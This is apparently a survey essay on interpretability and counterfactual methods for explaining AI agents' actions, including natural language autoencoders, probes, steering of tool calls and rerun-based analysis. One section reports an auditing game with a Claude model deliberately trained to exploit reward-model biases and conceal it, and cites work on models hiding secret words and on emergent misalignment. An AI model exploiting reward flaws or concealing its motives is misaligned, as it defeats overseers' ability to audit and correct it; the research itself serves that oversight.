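The benchmark's other track, causal variable localization, tests how well methods find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Each method identifies candidate features of an activation, and the benchmark usually scores these features by interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from causal abstraction.

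Distributed alignment search generally did best, as expected, because it uses the hypothesis to guide which directions it learns in the activation. SAE features did no better than neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation. On the questions about colours, the average accuracy across layers for the position of the correct option in Llama 3.1 8B was 77% for distributed alignment search, 66% for neurons and 58% for SAE features. This counts against using SAEs to find something researchers have already thought of, but it is weaker evidence about using them to discover things nobody had thought of.

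All the methods did badly at finding the carried one in two-digit addition. In Gemma 2 2B they were at chance, and in Llama the best average was 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't read. If the variable had been planted, a low score would clearly be the method's fault, but here nobody can tell which explanation is right.

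Later entries improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective ways to find circuits included combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. For intermediate variables, non-linear maps brought substantial gains. Those gains should be treated with some caution, given what Sutter and colleagues proved about flexible maps. Private test data provide some protection, at least in the John-and-Mary task, where the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

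### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, presents a method that needs no hypothesis and produces ordinary prose. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It uses only the description to estimate the numbers that made up the activation.

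If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely. The researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It starts at 0.3 to 0.4, after the two copies have practised on summaries written by another Claude model, and ends at 0.6 to 0.8.

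This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. Two models trained together could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the finished versions, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

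### The auditing game

To test whether the descriptions are useful, the researchers used a model with a planted motive. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

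The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

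This is a gain over the baseline, though at least 85% of the audits still failed. The comparison also depended on some helpful choices. The researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of versions trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the underlying motive. An investigator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules that credited evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand.

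Simple search can work even better. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously, although it has also used the method in pre-release audits of models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports mixed results. It applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of its original version. On detecting emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely, the method outperformed a baseline that did not use the models' internals but did worse than the best existing techniques for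 comparing models.

### Can the reconstruction catch a false claim?

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over details, especially themes that recur at several tokens. They also tested whether the reconstructor could help detect false claims. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

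Later results are less encouraging. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that used each description to pick out its activation from 40 candidates. This succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time after one claim in each was made false. Changing one token moved the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, when it was already 22 degrees away from the true one. So changing "the customer is owed a refund" to "the customer is not owed a refund" in a description of the shop's agent might barely change the reconstruction.

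*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, describes cases where the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording although its content was false. Studies also disagree about whether training increases false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. The latter paper reports that a richer training signal, based on distributions of possible activations instead of single ones, curbs the increase in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

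*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests closer to what auditors need. One checks whether the descriptions can distinguish errors caused by a misleading hint from other errors. The refund case is similar, with the memory note as the hint.

### No answer key for agents

None of these tests examined a model working as an agent over many steps. The planted circuits are in tiny models that each perform one task, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar, not as full validation. The auditing game uses a much larger model, but the researchers planted a motive in it. An auditor can therefore win by identifying that motive, without finding which layers produced a particular answer or how information reached them.

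An equivalent test for the shop would need an agent that reads a note early in a task and issues a refund twenty steps later because of it, through components the researchers had chosen. The note would have to affect the refund through those same components even as the context grew and the customer's replies changed. Nobody seems to have built such a benchmark. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe existing interpretability work on sequential decisions as limited to toy environments or static settings.

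Long transcripts would be a problem even if the correct answer were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript of a single task would require five million tokens of explanation.

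## Experiments inside the models of working agents

Researchers have no verified explanations of an agent's decisions to check their findings against, but they can still examine the agent's model while it works and see how much the usual methods reveal. One team studied an agent that kept trying to use nonexistent buttons and search boxes on live websites. Two researchers at the bank Barclays trained probes to predict, before each step, whether an agent needs a tool and how risky the next tool call will be.

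### Buttons that do not exist

Aghzal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, tasks such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car retailer. At each step, their software listed the actions available on the page, and the prompt told the model in capital letters not to choose any others. The researchers call an action that isn't on the list a hallucination. On the CarMax page, for example, the model tried to type into an unlisted search box instead of starting with a valid action such as clicking the "Shop" link. Of the 2,071 actions they collected from 300 episodes of up to ten steps, 32.6% were hallucinations.

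Most of the invented elements had sensible names, such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The same names appeared when the researchers converted the model's states in layers 21 to 27 into words. At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. The model seemed to have selected a type of action without checking whether the page allowed it.

The researchers trained probes at three points: the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything; the start of the selector, the text that identifies an element on the page; and the start of the selector's value, where the model names the element. At the end of the prompt, a probe on layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.80 on episodes it had not seen, so it would rank a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen valid action four times out of five.

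They then steered the model by pushing its activations towards the valid side of the probe's boundary. They counted a hallucination as fixed if the steered model chose an action on the list, and a valid action as broken if the steered model hallucinated. The table compares the best results for steering with the best result for changing attention heads and feed-forward blocks directly.

| Intervention | Fixed | Broken |
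|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the value, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Changing heads and feed-forward blocks at the start of the value | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The study's two best-known results, the early warning and the 85% correction, come from different moments. Steering at the point of the early warning fixed fewer than half of the hallucinations. The 85% correction came from steering after the model had started to write its action. The sample was also small. Every steering fix rate is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the 85% represents 35 of 41 hallucinations.

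If the best steering were applied to every action and the rates held, hallucinations would fall from 32.6% of actions to about 9.5%. About half of the remaining hallucinations would be new errors, made where the model would have chosen a valid action without steering. An action also only has to be on the list to count as valid, so an agent that clicked on the privacy policy instead of a nonexistent search box would count as fixed. Doubling the steering strength at the same point fixed no hallucinations and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

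### Looking for the cause of a hallucination

Earlier work had attributed some hallucinations to feed-forward blocks whose output outweighs that of the attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried about forty combinations of strengthening heads and weakening feed-forward blocks. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24, which fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations. Concentrating on the ten heads with the largest individual effects worked less well.

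Comparing 85% with 9% is a little unfair, because the researchers changed the components at the start of the value, when steering had also become less effective. Steering at that point still fixed 46.3%, though it broke more valid actions. A direction in the residual stream can collect small contributions from many components, so steering along it can work even when changing a small group of components does not.

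Tests on single components supported the same conclusion. Adding noise to one attention head at a time usually made little difference. Amplifying one feed-forward block tenfold sometimes produced a hallucination, but not the kind being investigated. In one case, a valid selector turned into a string that began "VA R-1000000000", which looks nothing like "Search make, model, or keyword". Damaging the answer by amplifying a block therefore does not show that the block caused the original mistake.

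The researchers conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That is probably right, but scaling whole heads and blocks up or down is a crude test. It would miss a small circuit that passes different information through the same heads.

They had more success with the input. In cases where the model had written "Search", they added noise to one part of the prompt at a time and measured the probability of that word. Noise in the task description left the probability at 0.67, while noise in the list of actions reduced it to 0.33. So the list mattered, even though "Search" was not on it. Restoring the original state at layer 27 brought back 0.36, but this is weak evidence about the route the information took. Layer 27 is the last layer, and restoring the final state where the model predicts the word should bring back almost everything, whatever the route.

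We can know that the list matters without knowing what about it led to "Search". It might be its length, the lack of an obvious next step, or one particular entry. Unlike a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a list of actions from a real web page has no single word to replace.

The relevant part of the input also differed from case to case. The prompt contained up to three of the agent's previous steps, and in half of the valid steps the agent had already used the same element. In those steps it could recover the name from its own history, so corrupting the list did not change its choice. Either source was enough, and this redundancy arose in ordinary use. An investigator who corrupted only the list would conclude that it was irrelevant in half of the steps and essential in many of the others.

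Activation patching with two real prompts would have been better than using noise, but the researchers couldn't find matching prompts because valid and hallucinated actions came from different sites, tasks and histories. They tried to make pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. This produced a hallucination only 38% of the time; otherwise, the model chose another valid action. One step later, the original and altered runs agreed on the next action in 28.1% of cases, and the overlap between the words on their pages had fallen to about a half.

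The 38% could still be useful for studying a single step, if researchers accepted that these pages might not be typical. But from the second step on, copying activations between the runs would mix states from different web pages.

Even the successful steering direction depended partly on formatting. When the researchers changed the list of actions in the prompt from JSON to a numbered list with the same elements, the direction fixed 58.1% of hallucinations instead of 85.4%, while the share of valid actions it broke stayed at 7.0%. The probes also became less accurate. The new prompt also asked for the answer in a different format, so both the model's input and its output had changed. The direction clearly captured something general, since it still fixed more than half of the hallucinations, but a company that redesigned its prompt would have to test the probe again.

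Finally, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to layer 27. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for tasks such as keeping track of a goal. The relevant features may also be in an earlier layer, since the researchers tried only one autoencoder, on the model's last layer, where much of the activation concerns the next word.

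### Warnings at the point of a tool call

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, wanted to warn of mistakes before an agent acts, because a log shows them only afterwards. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, with recorded multi-step tasks from a dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia. They cut each recording off just before a step and gave the model the text up to that point. They then averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens and converted them into SAE features at several layers. One probe used these features to predict whether the next step needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

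The probe for tool need was right on 75.3% of test steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half of the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The probe picks up a real signal but makes many mistakes. For GPT-OSS, it missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't.

The probe for risk scored higher, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but always answering "low" would have scored about 88.8% and 86.7% because most calls were low-risk. The number of high-risk calls it recognised is more informative, at 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. The risk levels came from keywords in the tools' names, so sending an email counted as high-risk and writing a file as medium-risk.

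Tatsat and Shater trained the probe for tool need on labels taken from the next action in the recording, not from what GPT-OSS or Gemma would have done. So the probe could be right that a step needed a tool even when the model was about to skip the call.

When Tatsat and Shater let GPT-OSS choose its own actions in 760 episodes, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions, which could help someone monitor an agent. But it had also flagged 74% of all the steps in the test set that needed a tool. It was apparently not detecting the model's decision, since it was about as likely to flag a step when the model was going to skip the call as at other times.

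*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* uses separate probes for whether a tool call is needed and whether the model makes one. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, steering along the direction of the second probe could produce missing calls and prevent unnecessary ones. The tests used arithmetic and factual questions, not long agent tasks.

### Which features, and features of what?

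Tatsat and Shater also looked at where the signal for tool need was strongest. Thirteen of the twenty most important features for GPT-OSS were in layer 23, the last of the six layers they monitored. Gemma's were concentrated in layers 40 and 53. They think this means the signal appears close to the point where the model commits to a decision. It might also appear there because late layers hold more information about whatever the model is about to write.

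The feature labels are not much help in deciding this. The strongest features for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", while those for risk in Gemma mostly concerned passwords and logins. These are plausible signs that a request needs a calculator or might give access to an account, but they describe the subject of the conversation. A classifier that read only the text might have used the same clues, and the study doesn't report a comparison with one. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison for the choice between tools, and the text-only classifier did about as well.

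An appendix reports that probes trained directly on the activations, without the SAE, scored higher on every measure for the original dataset. They reached 81.8% for tool need in GPT-OSS and 81.0% in Gemma. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and defend the SAE because it gives an auditor named features to inspect. Using it lowers accuracy by six to ten percentage points. Whether the named features justify that loss depends on whether their labels are right, and a language model produced the labels by summarising the texts on which each feature was most active.

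A test of whether the chosen features mattered set the strongest ones to zero and reran the probe on ten steps for each model. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of the ten readings and changed the estimated probability that a tool was needed by 0.43 on average. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only one reading. Removing random features had almost no effect.

This ablation removed features only from the probe's input. The models never ran without those features, so the experiment did not test whether either agent would have acted differently. Deleting a classifier's most useful inputs is almost certain to change its output. The result does indicate that the GPT-OSS probe relied on a few features, while the Gemma probe relied on many. Tatsat and Shater say that a claim about the model's actions would require intervening while it generates text.

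They also tested the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The probe for tool need agreed with the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. These scores are higher than those on the original data, but the new test had a different mix of steps. The error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool. If the probe results cover the same steps, always answering "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe by about ten points.

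The risk probe transferred badly: its ratings matched the assigned risk on fewer than half of the steps. In one stock-trading episode, it rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up an order or an account. An operator who blocked actions based on these ratings would have prevented the agent from checking its account balance.

### Detecting, changing and explaining

The web study and the Barclays study support a distinction between detecting, changing and explaining an agent's decision, which is easy to miss when people speak of "understanding" it. Researchers can detect a decision if something in the activations predicts it. They can change it if an intervention reliably produces a different action without spoiling other actions. To explain it, they would have to identify what produced the action in the actual run.

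Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A probe might correctly predict most of the shop's unwanted refunds only because it detects irritated customers, who receive more refunds for several reasons. Steering might prevent the refunds by making the model less likely to use any tool. The shop could then predict and prevent the refunds without knowing about the memory note.

| Study | Detecting | Changing | Explaining |
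|---|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues, web agent | AUROC of 0.80 before writing | 85.4% fixed, 7.0% broken, at a later point | The action list matters, but not known how |
| Tatsat and Shater, tool need | 75.3% and 71.4% | Not tested | Labelled features of the probe's reading |
| Wu and colleagues, which tool | AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 for wrong calls | 56% to 78% of tool pairs | Some heads that carry the preference |
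| Gong and colleagues, whether to call | Not the aim | All test prompts; 36.7% and 70.0% in agent tasks | A default to call, and features that suppress it |

The columns also need different controls. A probe should outperform a classifier that sees only the text, steering should outperform adding a random vector of the same length, and an explanation should predict what happens when researchers change the proposed cause. In the web study, researchers could not yet make such a prediction because the most specific cause they had found was the whole list of actions.

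### When one word controls the decision

The best evidence that researchers can get further comes from Gong and colleagues, who studied whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. They made the matched prompts that the web study lacked by changing only the verb in a programming task. Asking the model to "write" a function usually led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function led to a text reply. They built 500 such pairs for Qwen3-8B and kept only pairs in which the verb reversed the decision.

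In matched pairs, activation patching restored the tool call in every test case by copying the layer 24 state from the "write" prompt to the "discuss" prompt at the last position only. The researchers then asked how this state arises. They expected verbs such as "write" to produce a signal for calling a tool, but mostly found the reverse.

The surrounding prompt already made a tool call likely. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral request and 0.004 with a request to analyse or discuss. Removing the template that shows the model how to format a tool call brought the probability close to zero for both. With only the template, and no tool descriptions or role instructions, it was close to 1 for both. So the template made calling the default, and verbs like "discuss" suppressed it.

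They also found features that carried out part of the suppression. Switching off five of the 655,360 features in the layers they examined raised the rate of tool calls on the "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5%, with the wording of the request unchanged. This goes beyond detecting and changing because it links the words in the prompt to the action through features that the researchers could switch off. The account is still partial, since about three quarters of the prompts continued to produce text.

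If the shop's agent calls tools by default, the shop may learn more about the refund by asking why nothing stopped the agent than by asking what prompted it.

This result contradicts Aghzal and colleagues less than it first appears to, because Gong and colleagues also found a widely distributed computation when they searched for a circuit. Copying the activations of 18 core components into the other run could restore the preference for a tool call, but random sets of the same size recovered almost 98% of it. Another method needed 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81%. With 2,000 connections, the circuit recovered none of the preference, even though it already contained all 18 core components. The decision passes through one direction that researchers can find and manipulate, but a large part of the model helps to produce it.

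The tasks probably explain the remaining difference. Whether to call a tool is a choice between two options, and in Qwen3-8B a single token determines it. When an agent names an element on a web page, the answer could be any text. A single word also controlled the outcome in the cases Gong and colleagues studied, which they had selected for that reason.

Gong and colleagues tested how far the findings extend beyond those cases. The same direction controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails after they adjusted its length. In agent tasks, the directions they built for seven models changed between 47.9% and 85.0% of decisions on average. These results support the claim that the directions control decisions. However, Gong and colleagues point out that a request without an explicit verb might lead to the same state by another route, so the account of suppression may not apply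 to it. A direction can therefore work in new situations where the explanation for it does not hold.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) independently reports a single direction for the decision to call a tool. It notes that this was not obvious in advance, because the tools are described in the context rather than learned in training.

### Using the readings during a task

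If a model's activations reveal which tool it should use, the simplest way to apply this would be to replace the model's tool call with the tool predicted from its activations. Wu and colleagues tried this with five models on twenty airline customer-service tasks. The replacement changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points. A 30-point change is only six tasks, so the estimates are rough, but they show little sign of a benefit. A prediction that is usually right can still make a task fail if it is wrong at one important step.

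The same team also found that a request was more likely to lead to a wrong call when its internal state lay about equally close to two tools. On three of four models, this predicted errors better than the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the team did not set a threshold for stopping a call. Steering never switched a call between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. On a set of real tools, it could change the subject area of the tool called but not choose between tools within that area.

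Simpler controls also have drawbacks. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that letting a model reason before acting almost eliminated unnecessary tool calls but caused more missed ones. Rewording the instructions shifted the balance between the two errors but never removed the tradeoff. The paper therefore argues for intervening only on prompts that a detector flags, which is a sensible use of detection even without an explanation.

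Most of these experiments concern one decision at a time. Esakkiraja and colleagues came closer to studying plans by steering a model before it began to reason and observing changes in both its reasoning and its tool calls, but their experiment still covers only what happens between reading a request and answering it. In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues distinguish errors in writing an action, such as a malformed argument, from errors that develop over a trajectory, such as drifting away from the goal or persisting with a plan after evidence against it. They place the invented buttons in the second group because the model seems to commit to a strategy first and name an element afterwards. But their probes examined each step separately. To show that a commitment formed at step two caused an invented button at step six, they would have to trace the commitment through four changes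 of page.

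## Explaining one action from its record and by rerunning the agent

The shop can investigate its refund without looking inside the model. It can check the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. It can also rerun the agent from the decision point with something in the context changed, and see whether the agent issues the refund again. An outside auditor could do the same even if only the developer can read the model's activations.

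### What a record adds to feature scores

Many established explanation methods score the features of a single input, such as the words in a job advert. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores with explanations based on an agent's whole trajectory. Feature scores worked well enough on a simple task, sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT. When the researchers perturbed the data, the word rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 for one classifier and 0.61 for another.

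They then collected trajectories from two benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each trajectory without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked where the agent broke any of six rules, which included choosing a suitable tool and keeping track of the task's state.

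On the airline tasks, 52.6% of failed runs were flagged for losing track of the state, compared with 19.4% of successful runs. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of flagged runs and 73.5% of unflagged ones. An engineer can use the flag to decide where to look, for example at the step where the agent began to rely on an outdated booking.

The samples are small, though. Only 16 airline runs seem to have had the flag, and the percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper lists 28 and 22. The agent succeeded in only two of the 33 AssistantBench runs. Poor tool choice was flagged only in failed runs, which Chaduvula and colleagues treat as a sign that it prevents success. But if the 15 flags had been assigned at random, there would have been about a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

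To compare this with feature attribution, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, one for each rule. They trained a small model to predict success from these features and scored the features with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They conclude that attribution can summarise many runs but cannot locate the fault in a particular one. It could not have done so in this experiment, because the six features contain no information about individual steps. Scoring the passages that an agent read before one action, as Qian and colleagues' method does, would be a fairer test of attribution.

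Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) check the record more systematically in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. Their software splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it notes whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether the record contains evidence for that, either in the agent's text or in a tool's output. A language model proposes these entries, and fixed rules reject any that don't point to a suitable place in the record.

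In the refund case, one requirement would be to find out where the parcel is. If the agent issues a refund and closes the conversation before any tool has returned a location, it is acting as if the location were known. The software would label this step "ungrounded", which is useful because an ordinary error log would show nothing wrong.

The researchers tested the software on 548 records of agents answering questions from GAIA and HotpotQA, two benchmarks that require several steps of research or reasoning. For 32 of these records, they compared the software's reports with reference versions written by hand. The reports scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.06 when the same language model filled in the whole form at once. The 0.06 does not mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false, because an entry with even one mistake counted as a complete miss and the form was designed for the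 researchers' own method.

The benefit is clearer in the prose explanations. Human evaluators gave a positive overall rating to 97% of those based on the software's reports and 31% of those a model wrote directly from the raw record. The direct approach also failed to produce an explanation for 18% of the 548 records, even after 20 attempts.

Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the record, which is a weaker condition than reporting what produced the behaviour. Even a perfect report on the refund could not show whether the memory note affected the decision, and the Minimal Explanation Packet has the same limitation. Vineis and colleagues also stress that their method can explain only what the system logged.

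A large set of records may explain what a single record can't. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, explain agents whose internals can't be inspected by observing them and estimating how often they take each action in each kind of situation. With thousands of conversations, the shop could find out whether refunds are more common when the note is in the context. But if the harness mostly retrieves the note when customers complain, the complaints might explain the refunds. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, argue that this is a general weakness of interaction logs, which contain correlations without controlled variation. To find out what the note does, the shop has to change it and keep everything else the same.

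### Changing the context and running the agent again

Work on counterfactual explanations of automated decisions usually starts from a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for an algorithm to reach another decision, such as how much more a loan applicant would have had to earn. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) defines the term for language models. If a model gives output $y$ for input $x$, a counterfactual explanation is a different input $x'$ that would lead to a specific other output $y'$. For the shop, $x$ is the context at the decision point, $y$ is the refund and $y'$ is tracking the parcel.

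To test whether a memory note influenced an action, investigators need to choose a decision point after the agent has read the note but before it has written anything based on it. If they restart the agent after it has written "refunds have worked well before", deleting the note may change nothing, because that sentence still gives the agent the same information.

The change should be small and produce a context that the agent could plausibly encounter. As with baselines for patching, deleting the note and replacing it with one that praises tracking would test different things. If investigators don't know what to change, a model can suggest edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the same model classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that the label should change, and then classify the edited version. In one variant, the model must first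 identify the main reason for its original answer and then edit that part of the text.

The rerun must also start without traces of the first run. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* recommends testing an edited input in a new context window, because the original answer could bias the new one. An agent can also leave traces outside the context window. If it saved the refund to its memory, the shop must restore the memory to its earlier state before the rerun.

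A single rerun is not enough, since models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Suppose the shop restarts the agent 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. These numbers are invented. The agent issues 24 refunds with the note and 6 without, so the rates are 0.80 and 0.20. The difference and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30}} \approx 0.20.$$

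The note probably raises the refund rate by 40 to 80 percentage points in this situation. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the shop would need about 490 runs of each kind. That could be expensive for a long task, although each run can stop once the agent makes the choice.

### Would this refund have happened anyway?

The customer or the shop's accountant may want to know whether the refund the agent actually paid depended on the note. The reruns show how often the agent would issue a refund after the change, but they do not directly answer that question, because the agent sometimes pays without the note.

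Let $p_1$ be the refund rate with the note and $p_0$ the rate without it. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the agent would not have issued the refund without the note, given that it had the note and did issue one. If the investigators varied the note independently of everything else, then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le \mathrm{PN} \le \min\left(1, \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

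With rates of 0.80 and 0.20, PN lies between 0.75 and 1. The data give a range because no run both has the note and lacks it, so they don't show how outcomes with the note pair with outcomes without it. The table gives two possible pairings.

| What would happen | Share of runs if PN is 0.75 | Share of runs if PN is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund with or without the note | 20% | 0% |
| Refund only with the note | 60% | 80% |
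| Refund only without the note | 0% | 20% |
| No refund either way | 20% | 0% |

Both columns give refunds in 80% of runs with the note and 20% without it, so more reruns of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The right-hand column requires the note to prevent a refund in a fifth of runs, which seems unlikely for a note that praises refunds. If the note never prevents a refund, PN is exactly 0.75. But the claim that it never does is an assumption about the agent, and a different edit could easily violate it.

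The bounds also depend on estimated rates, so with only 30 runs of each kind, the lower bound could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

### Keeping the randomness fixed

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between the effect of an intervention and a true counterfactual. A true counterfactual concerns one text the model has already produced, and is what the model would have written instead after the intervention, with the same random draws.

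Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build this into the sampler, the part of the software that picks each token. The sampler draws a random number $u_t$ for every token $t$ from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_t$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \,(\log p_t + u_t).$$

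This selects tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigned. The software stores the state of the random number generator, so it can recreate the same $u_t$ and apply them to the probabilities from an edited context.

In the shop example, suppose refunding and tracking are the only options and a single token decides between them. With the note, the log odds of a refund are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, so the agent issues a refund whenever $u_{\text{issue}} - u_{\text{track}}$ is above $-1.39$. Without the note, the difference has to exceed $+1.39$. If the stored difference was 0.5, the agent would certainly have tracked the parcel without the note. If it was 2.0, the agent would have issued the refund anyway.

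*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* infers likely values for the random numbers from what the agent did, so the method works even if nobody stored them. Differences above $-1.39$ occur in 80% of runs and those above $+1.39$ in 20%, so a quarter of the refunds would have happened without the note, and PN is 0.75. PN is a single value here instead of a range only because, with two options, under this sampler the note can never prevent a refund.

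Two samplers can give different values of PN for the same action probabilities. Suppose the agent can also hand the customer to a human. With the note, it tracks with probability 0.1, issues a refund with 0.8 and hands over with 0.1. Without the note, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The Gumbel method gives a PN of about 0.76. Another standard sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and assigns each action a stretch of that range, in a fixed order. If the order is track, refund, human, refunds occupy 0.1 to 0.9 with the note and 0.8 to 1.0 without it. These stretches overlap only from 0.8 to 0.9, so one in eight of the refunds issued with the note would have happened without it, and PN is 0.875. An outsider could not determine which value is right from any set of reruns without information about the sampler.

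Chatzi and colleagues defend the Gumbel method partly because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the original token should stay the same unless the edit makes it less likely relative to some alternative. They acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether this is always appropriate, and that two common settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such methods always raise the probability of the token the model originally chose. In the two-option example, the agent's chance of issuing a refund without the note rises from 0.20 to 0.25 once we know it issued one with the note. That is reasonable if the same luck would have applied in both cases, but the reruns give no evidence that it would have.

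Rerunning a model with the same random numbers can reveal effects that averages hide. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent people for a census, and the invented men and women had the same median income. When they changed a person's sex and reran the model with the same random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose.

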